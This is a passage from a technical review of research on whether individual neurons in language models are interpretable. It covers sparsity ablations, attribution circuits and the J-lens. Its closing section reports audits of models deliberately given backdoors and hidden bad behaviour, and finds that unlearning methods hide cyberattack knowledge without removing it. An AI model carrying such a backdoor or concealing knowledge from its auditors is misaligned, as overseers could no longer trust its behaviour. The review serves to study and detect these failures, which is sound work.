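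This is compatible with the finding that experts contain some clean neurons, because an expert with hundreds of neurons can serve many purposes even if each neuron has only one. The paths also resemble spread-out features, but their information lies in a combination of choices across layers rather than in weak activations within one layer. With 32 experts per layer, nine choices allow about 35 trillion paths, so a whole path can be specific even if each choice is very coarse, and someone who examined one expert at a time would miss this.

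## Reading ordinary neurons by their strongest activations

SoLU, sparse autoencoders and TopK layers are all attempts to get around the neurons of ordinary language models, which seem too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this problem mostly doesn't exist. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study a model's neurons directly, without changing its architecture or training a second network.

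### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its MLP layers are gated, so each neuron's activation is a product that depends on two sets of input weights, g and u:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

If g · x is 3, the first factor is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. Positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions and can serve different purposes, so Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

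The 90% figure is the share of clean poles, not of monosemantic neurons. The share of neurons that are clean at both poles could be lower, and would be 81% if a neuron's two poles were independent. Even those neurons could represent two unrelated things, one for each sign. Counting poles is still reasonable because later layers can respond differently to the two signs.

Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes. One neuron in his essay responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In his experience, including weaker activations mostly adds related things like these. When he considered only strong activations, in smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

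The definition of "strong" can also easily change whether a neuron appears to respond to one feature or several. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens and reaches a maximum of 10, but exceeds 5 on only 20 of them. Someone who studies the upper half of its range will read 20 tokens, while someone who studies the upper half of its activations by rank will read 500.

Earlier counts were very different. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of their one-layer model 0 out of 14. The same year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that led to *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons in GPT-2 and then tried to predict the neurons' activations from the explanations. Cammarata reports that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

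The contrast between 1.7% and 90% exaggerates how much has changed, because the two figures measure different things. The 2023 figure counts neurons whose explanations predicted their activations well, while the Qwen audits counted poles that had one main job, even if nobody could describe that job precisely. The models and tools also differed, and poor tools can make a neuron seem harder to interpret than it is. For example, one of Cammarata's tools reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

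### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

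*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts out responding to rapeseed flowers. It then also responds to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

Superposition would produce a different mixture, because features in the toy models share neurons when they rarely occur together, and knowing two of a neuron's features doesn't help predict a third. Under recursive generalization, each new feature is related to an earlier one. Neurons would then be easier to study, because a researcher who found an odd response could look for the steps that led to it.

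But people are good at finding connections, and most of us could link "rapeseed" and "broccoli" even if a random process had paired them. Training provides a better test, because the theory predicts that the intermediate steps appear first. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A fair control would be to give other researchers a mixture of real neurons and random pairs of responses, and count how often they found a convincing path in each.

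How the neuron will be used also matters. Recursive generalization explains why it responds to "do it yourself" as well as "diy", but those responses are still false alarms for someone who wants a detector for the word "diy".

### InceptionV1, retrained

Much of the case against superposition comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found the cat and car neuron. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and the fronts of cars all excite it, while round objects suppress it. His team reached the new reading after they began making the optimised images follow the activations that real photographs produce, and studying what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it.

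Cammarata has also withdrawn the circuit example that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons could read the car feature back out of this combination, but he now says that nothing does. 高 reports that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, which is useful for recognising both dogs and cars.

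When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for specific cars. He concludes that the original architecture had made the neurons hard to interpret and that weak tools had made the problem look worse than it was.

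In a more extreme experiment, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This last result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy models, features shared neurons only when they were rare, but curves appear in nearly every photograph. The theory of superposition might therefore predict a few broad curve detectors too. The models of different sizes are a better test because they include late layers, where features such as a particular kind of car are rare. But an image classifier with a fixed list of categories has far fewer rare features to represent than a language model.

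*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, another old image classifier. Explanations based on its neurons were both less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and that newer designs have cleaner neurons. Repeating the comparison on one of his retrained networks would test that reply.

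### Why superposition might stop at the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that language models use superposition to compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons of their MLP layers. She limits this to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress features.

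One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In the smallest GPT-2 model, for example, 36,864 neurons all write to a residual stream of 768 numbers. If every neuron contributed something different, the stream would need 48 times as many dimensions to keep the contributions at right angles.

Another reason is interference, which Linsefors thinks would be too great if models used superposition everywhere. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04. If a hundred other features are present, each at strength 1, their false contributions to a reading typically add up to about 0.36. A neuron devoted to one feature can remove most of this noise by staying inactive until its input is well above that level. If the neuron has to serve many overlapping features, its activation becomes ambiguous, and the next reading already contains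 noise. Models might correct such errors in some other way, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits.

Her last reason is an empirical result from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD found fewer active subcomponents in MLP layers than there are neurons, and we would expect it to find more if the layers computed many more things than they have neurons. But this argument relies on VPD finding nearly everything. The record of sparse autoencoders is a reason to be careful about assuming that, especially for rare components, which would be the easiest to miss.

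Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree about the residual stream. They explain that even perfectly separated features would interfere with each other there, because models write and read them through too few dimensions. But they describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in a way that depends on context. So the dispute is about the neurons, and settling it takes measurements on large models rather than general arguments.

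### Removing the weakest 92%

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata co-wrote it. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest of these activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did not change a shared expert that is always on. The loss was 2.9% higher than the intact model's.

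This experiment addresses the worry about SoLU's weak activations more directly than most earlier experiments because it removes all the weak activations at once instead of one at a time. If spread-out features in the experts contributed much to the model's predictions on ordinary text, the loss should have risen far more.

A rise of 2.9% is still not negligible. If the normal loss is 2, it becomes 2.058, which makes the correct token about 6% less probable on average. Bushnaq has pointed out that the same increase in loss is much worse for a good model than for a poor one, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 does more harm than going from 4.5 to 5.0. This is partly because no model can predict text perfectly. If 1.7 of the loss of 2 came from unpredictability in the text, the model could improve by at most 0.3, and removing the weak activations adds about a fifth of that to the loss.

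The figure could also understate how sparse the neurons are. Ranking neurons by activation alone ignores the length of their output vectors, so it will discard some that matter. Ranking them by effect might remove just as many neurons with less harm to the model's performance. An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used gradients to find the neurons that affect an output and concluded that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

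Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. They then identify which other neurons drive these activations and which ones they affect, and group activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were polysemantic, and others had a second mode that was easy to overlook. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

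### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues described the neurons using AI agents that ran experiments on each one and summarised the results in words. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

With equal numbers of active and random passages, a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. But random passages are easy to tell from active ones. The description "ships" would probably do almost as well as "the Titanic", because few random passages mention any ship. The test would need to include passages about other ships to show that the neuron responds to the Titanic in particular.

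A judge that is 95% accurate on balanced passages can also raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, and wrongly pick 4,995 others. The neuron would fire in only about 2% of the passages the judge picked.

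A harder test asked the judge to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then measured how much of the damage the simulated activations could repair. They expressed this as a share of the most that the test could restore:

share recovered = (loss without the neuron − loss with simulated activations) / (loss without the neuron − best restored loss)

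The simulation recovered 73% of the loss that the best possible replacement would recover. In an invented example, the normal loss on some passages is 2.00, removing the neuron raises it to 2.10, and the best possible replacement brings it back to 2.02, a recovery of 0.08. A simulation that recovers 73% of that 0.08 brings the loss to about 2.04, which repairs 58% of the total damage. The gap between 73% and 58% depends on my choice of 2.02, but the reported share is never lower than the share of the total damage.

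Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, warned that measuring recovery against zeroed activations gives "misleadingly big numbers". He was writing about sparse autoencoders, where the comparison often involves zeroing a whole layer or residual stream. Zeroing one neuron is much less drastic, so the objection is weaker here. More importantly, the simulation covers only high activations. It shows that a short description captures much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but it does not test the rest of the neuron's range.

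In the last test, new text written with the help of the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a wrong description, so it is good evidence that the descriptions identify what makes the neurons fire most strongly, rather than something that often appears alongside the cause in the collection.

### Larger models need more neurons

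The sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, including 17 ordinary ("dense") models and six mixture-of-experts models. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, instead of fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

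The *share* of neurons fell as the dense models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose in every dense family, although by very different amounts:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
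| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The budget itself may explain a small part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. It is 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2 and 0.087 for one with a loss of 3.

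Even the Qwen model that Goodfire tested looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert's neurons, which the original experiment always kept. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same budget.

The results don't fully support the study's title, because each neuron could still have one clear job even if a model used 286,000 of them on a token. The study measures how many neurons take part, not what they mean, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%. The results do weaken the hope that clean neurons would make a large model easy to follow. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, so researchers would still need a way to pick out the few neurons that matter for a particular question.

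The study also found a possible reason why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look so selective, with their strongest activations falling on only a few distinct tokens. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. If an expert received only chemistry text, a neuron that responds to any capital letter would look like a detector for the symbols of chemical elements. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity seems to come from sorting the tokens into groups.

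The selectivity is still real, because the neuron receives only those tokens in the running model. But this also means that results from experts may not carry over to dense models, although Cammarata found the two kinds roughly similar in his audits. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

### Text that nobody sampled

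All these measurements also depend on the text that researchers feed to the model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation is worth most in new situations, where nobody knows yet what the model will do. A description that works on familiar documents may fail there. The post asks what text Goodfire used and suggests several kinds that would make a harder test:

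- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in later training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions would fail on such text. But something similar happened in BERT, where the same neuron seemed to represent song lyrics in one collection of text and historical events in another. Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by their outputs instead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they list such changes among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

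A very large collection of text helps find rare kinds of text that activate a neuron, but only if they activate it strongly. In 10 billion tokens, a kind of text that makes up one token in a billion accounts for about ten tokens. These will appear among the top examples if they activate the neuron more strongly than anything else does. But if they activate it half as strongly as the main feature, thousands of other passages may rank above them, and a description based on the strongest passages will leave them out.

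### What 2.9% can hide

An average rise in loss can similarly hide large errors on a few tokens. With a normal loss of 2, the budget of 2.9% is an average rise of 0.058 per token. The loss could rise slightly on every token, or it could stay the same on 99% of tokens and rise by 5.8 on the remaining 1%, making the correct token about 330 times less probable in those cases.

Rare behaviour hardly affects the average loss. Suppose a behaviour matters on one token in a million, and removing the weak activations raises the loss on those tokens by 10. The correct token becomes about 22,000 times less probable, so the behaviour has in effect disappeared, but the average loss rises by only 0.00001. The model could lose 5,800 behaviours of this kind before the average loss rose by 0.058.

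Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened. A rare behaviour may well depend on a few strongly active neurons, which the procedure keeps. But rare features that are also spread over many weak activations could vanish from the reduced model without visibly changing the average. The 2.9% is therefore good evidence about how the model handles ordinary text, but it offers very little reassurance to someone looking for signs of deception that occur once in ten million tokens.

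Researchers could learn more from the same ablation by reporting how the rise in loss varies across tokens, especially the largest increases. They could also run it on text chosen for the behaviour they are studying. If a model still responded to jailbreaks in the same way after losing 92% of its expert activations, we could be more confident that the strong activations contain what matters for that behaviour. If its responses changed, researchers would have reason to study the weak activations.

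## Judging neurons by what they add to the output

Ranking neurons by how strongly they activate can miss some that matter to the model's answer, as happened with SAE latents on the Kobe Bryant prompt. Tigges and colleagues partly accounted for this by grouping activations by their connections to other neurons. Other researchers start from the output and work out which neurons a particular answer depends on or which words a neuron makes more likely.

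### Tracing an answer back to neurons

Arora and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons, pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". The first should continue with "are" and the second with "is". They measured how much higher the model scored the right verb than the wrong one.

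They then estimated each neuron's share of this difference, much as Templeton and colleagues had done for SAE latents, but using the change in activation between the two sentences:

attributionᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × gᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original sentence, aᵢ′ is its activation on the other sentence, and gᵢ is the gradient of the score for that neuron.

The gradient describes only very small changes, so the estimate can be wrong when an activation changes a lot. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 4, but a later neuron responds only to the amount above 1. The real effect is 3, but the gradient at 4 is 1, which gives an estimate of 4. Integrated gradients, the method used in most earlier work, averages the gradient at several points between 0 and 4. The true average is 0.75, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives 3. With ten evenly spaced points, eight are above 1 and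 the estimate is 3.2. But each point requires another backward pass through the model.

Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs a single backward pass. RelP treats some quantities as constants, including the attention pattern, the number each normalisation step divides by, and the sigmoid inside the activation function. Where the model multiplies two quantities, as in gated neurons, RelP gives each half the credit.

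The gated neuron in the previous section had two factors, SiLU(3) and 2, and an activation of about 5.7. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient gives 6.5 for the first and 5.7 for the second, which add up to more than twice the activation. RelP gives each input half the activation, about 2.86, so the two add up to it exactly. The researchers used these approximations only to choose neurons, and tested their choices in the unmodified model.

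### About 200 neurons for a verb

To test a circuit, they kept the neurons with the highest attributions and set all the others to their average activations. They measured the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing)

"With nothing" means every neuron is at its average. If the right verb leads by 4 in the whole model, by 3.8 with only the circuit and by 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the lead should disappear.

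They chose the circuits using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs. Some patterns include a distracting noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like". With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. This total counts a neuron once for each token where it matters.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers had used an MLP layer's *output* instead of its activations. The output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, written in the coordinates of the residual stream. A single neuron can contribute to every coordinate, so preserving its effect may require keeping thousands of them. Circuits made from activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the activation function gives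 them a privileged basis.

They also built circuits from public SAEs for the same model. With integrated gradients, the SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits, but RelP eliminated the difference. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, whereas the SAE circuits could include the SAE's error as one of their parts. The main comparison covers one grammatical task and one family of SAEs, so a better SAE might still produce smaller circuits. But the result removes one of the main reasons for assuming that neurons need larger circuits.

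For most behaviours, nobody can write a matching sentence that differs in only one respect. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced aᵢ′ with zero and repeated the attribution step. Neuron activations still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

This result is good evidence against a hidden feature spread over many weakly active neurons. If the model had spread the subject's number evenly over a thousand such neurons, the best 200 would have recovered only about a fifth of the score. Someone reading top examples can miss a group of weak activations, but this test would reveal it because whatever the group contributes would be missing from the total.

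However, the test covers only what differs between singular and plural sentences. A neuron that is equally active on both can stay at its average without affecting the result, even if the model uses it to detect that the text is English or to predict that a verb comes next. This helps explain why 200 neurons are enough here, while inneratom-ai found that dense models need tens or hundreds of thousands per token. Those experiments set the remaining neurons to zero and tried to preserve the whole prediction.

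A small number of neurons can also have too many connections to read in a diagram, even for a task as simple as choosing between "is" and "are". For that task, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and estimated how much of the score passed directly from each neuron to each later one. They needed about 100,000 of these connections to get faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

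In the second task, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model 50 questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. To get from Dallas to Austin, the model has to use the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had traced this reasoning in another model using transcoders that span several layers.

For the Dallas question, attribution picked out 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for Dallas, two for Texas, four that promote naming a capital and three that promote "Austin". The descriptions came from an earlier project that labelled neurons by the text that activates them. Some of them give little idea of the neuron's role. For example, one of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and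 the description of one "Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

To check each group's proposed role, the researchers multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" changed the top answer, and the new answers fitted the proposed roles. The "state" neurons may duplicate information found elsewhere in the model, or they may affect the probabilities without changing the top answer. The test is fairly lenient because the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group.

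One neuron in layer 23 had a more general effect. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The neuron therefore seems to help the model get from a state to its capital, whichever state it is.

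This explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, although each passed the threshold for inclusion by accounting for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. A hundred neurons in one layer that contributed 0.4% each would supply 40% of that score, but none would appear in the circuit. The verb experiment would have revealed such a gap because it measured how well the circuit reproduced the score. Steering a few groups doesn't measure this. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest better ways of grouping and describing them.

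### A neuron that adds "John"

An attribution score applies to one answer, so it doesn't provide a general label for a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead tried to describe what a neuron adds whenever it is active. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, so its effect should be easier to describe than the many kinds of text that activate it.

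To turn these vectors into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers had introduced a few months earlier in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Geva and colleagues had read GPT-2's output vectors by applying the model's final scoring matrix to them directly. That assumes a direction has the same meaning in a middle layer as it does at the end. The J-lens first estimates what the later layers do to the direction:

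J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

token scores = W · J · v

The derivative ∂h_final / ∂h is a matrix called the Jacobian. It gives the change in the final residual stream for a small change in the residual stream at an earlier layer. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones, to get one matrix J for each layer. W is the scoring matrix and v is the neuron's output vector.

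Suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 0) and the scoring matrix's vector for "John" is (0, 1). Reading the output vector directly gives "John" a score of 0, but if the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the J-lens gives "John" a score of 1.

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It contributes to the answer "John" on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output has one simple description, although someone who saw only the two prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The automatic label, which is based on the neuron's activations, omits that description.

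In a gated neuron, the factor SiLU(g · x) acts as a gate and is close to zero when the gate is shut. Whenever this neuron's gate is open, its other factor is negative, which makes its activation negative. A researcher therefore has to apply the lens to −v to understand what the neuron adds to the output.

Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because it is a share of cases, not poles. A neuron can also respond to completely unrelated text without adding two unrelated concepts at once, as the John neuron does. That may not matter for predicting the model's next word, but it matters for finding out what the model has noticed, because activity in the John neuron could mean hacking or the Bible.

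The J-lens may also miss a second meaning. It assigns directions only to single tokens, and its readings are mostly impossible to interpret in roughly the first third of a model. More importantly, *Verbalizable Representations* reports that most of a model's features lie outside the part of the residual stream that the lens captures. A model can still write fluently and parse its input when that part is suppressed, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. An output vector could therefore promote "John" and also carry grammatical information that the lens doesn't show.

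Averaging can also hide an effect. If a vector raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and learns weights for combining them. These weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new lens is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it still uses a single matrix per layer, so it can't represent a direction whose effect depends on the context.

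Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes it more reasonable to add up what neurons in different layers contribute to the same concept, which is useful for a feature spread over many layers. One possible reason the J-lens is still needed is that meanings stay much the same through the middle of the model and change mainly near the end, where its representations become more closely tied to the next word.

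### Facts spread over related neurons

Their third finding is the most relevant to spread-out features. Researchers had found that models seem to recall facts using many neurons, and took this as a reason not to study neurons individually. Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, and the fact reached the answer by several paths that people could interpret.

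Ablating one neuron at a time would give the wrong impression of a fact spread across many neurons, as it does for other spread-out features. If the right answer leads the runner-up by 3, and forty neurons each add 0.1 to that lead, the answer changes only when at least 31 of them are ablated.

The single neuron that could change most of the answers about capitals doesn't seem to store any particular fact. Without its normal contribution, the model tends to name the state instead of the capital, and it may still represent the link between Texas and Austin. A general operation could depend heavily on one neuron even if each fact it works on involves many neurons, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict, even though they used the same chat model.

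So "spread out" can describe two different situations. In the example used for SoLU, a hundred neurons each had an unrelated main function and also carried a small part of one shared feature, so reading the neurons one at a time would not reveal that feature. With the facts that Shone and Dunlap studied, each neuron usually gives some clue to the fact. A reader might find neurons for Texas, state capitals and Austin and guess how they fit together, so the fact is fairly easy to recognise, even though it is hard to remove.

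Their result makes the first situation seem less common than the toy models suggested, at least for factual recall, though it may still occur elsewhere. Facts suit this method well because the researchers know the right answer in advance and the lens can display it as a word. A tendency to flatter users or hide mistakes has no single word as its output. The neurons behind such a tendency might also have related meanings, but we can't infer that from the neurons involved in recalling who wrote a Gospel.

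The finding also changes how researchers should search for a feature's neurons. If the neurons have related meanings, researchers can find a few and then look for others with similar descriptions or output vectors. They should then ablate the whole group together. If the neurons have nothing recognisable in common, this search would find only some of them, and the effect on the answer that remained after ablation would show how much was missing.

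### Detecting harmful text and auditing models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether these readings are good enough to use by trying neurons on several safety tasks in open models. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by their top examples, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. Using the neurons required no further training or labelled examples.

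The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

The gap in detection could mean that some of the evidence for harmful text lies in weak activations outside the selected neurons. A classifier can add up small clues from thousands of neurons, and sparse probes on the Pythia models sometimes kept improving until they used about a thousand. But the labels also give the classifier an advantage, because it learns from them exactly where the researchers draw the line between harmful and harmless text. Training a classifier on only the selected neurons, with the same labels, would help separate the two explanations. If it still did worse than a classifier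 with access to every neuron, the missing information would have to be in the neurons left out.

To audit finetuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron before finetuning. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a known problem. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others behaved badly in general after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours.

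Some of their auditing methods work from the weights, so they avoid a problem with top examples, which can't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never occurs in the text that researchers collected. Finetuning tended to reuse what neurons already did, so descriptions from the original model remained useful. The approach requires a copy of the model from before finetuning. It should work best when the training changes a few neurons a lot, since a behaviour produced by tiny changes to many neurons would be harder to notice.

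The same comparison gave a less reassuring result for "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the methods whose effects generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. We might expect this if many neurons represent each fact, because blocking the answer takes fewer changes than altering all those neurons. A model can therefore fail every question about a subject while the neurons that represent it remain largely intact.
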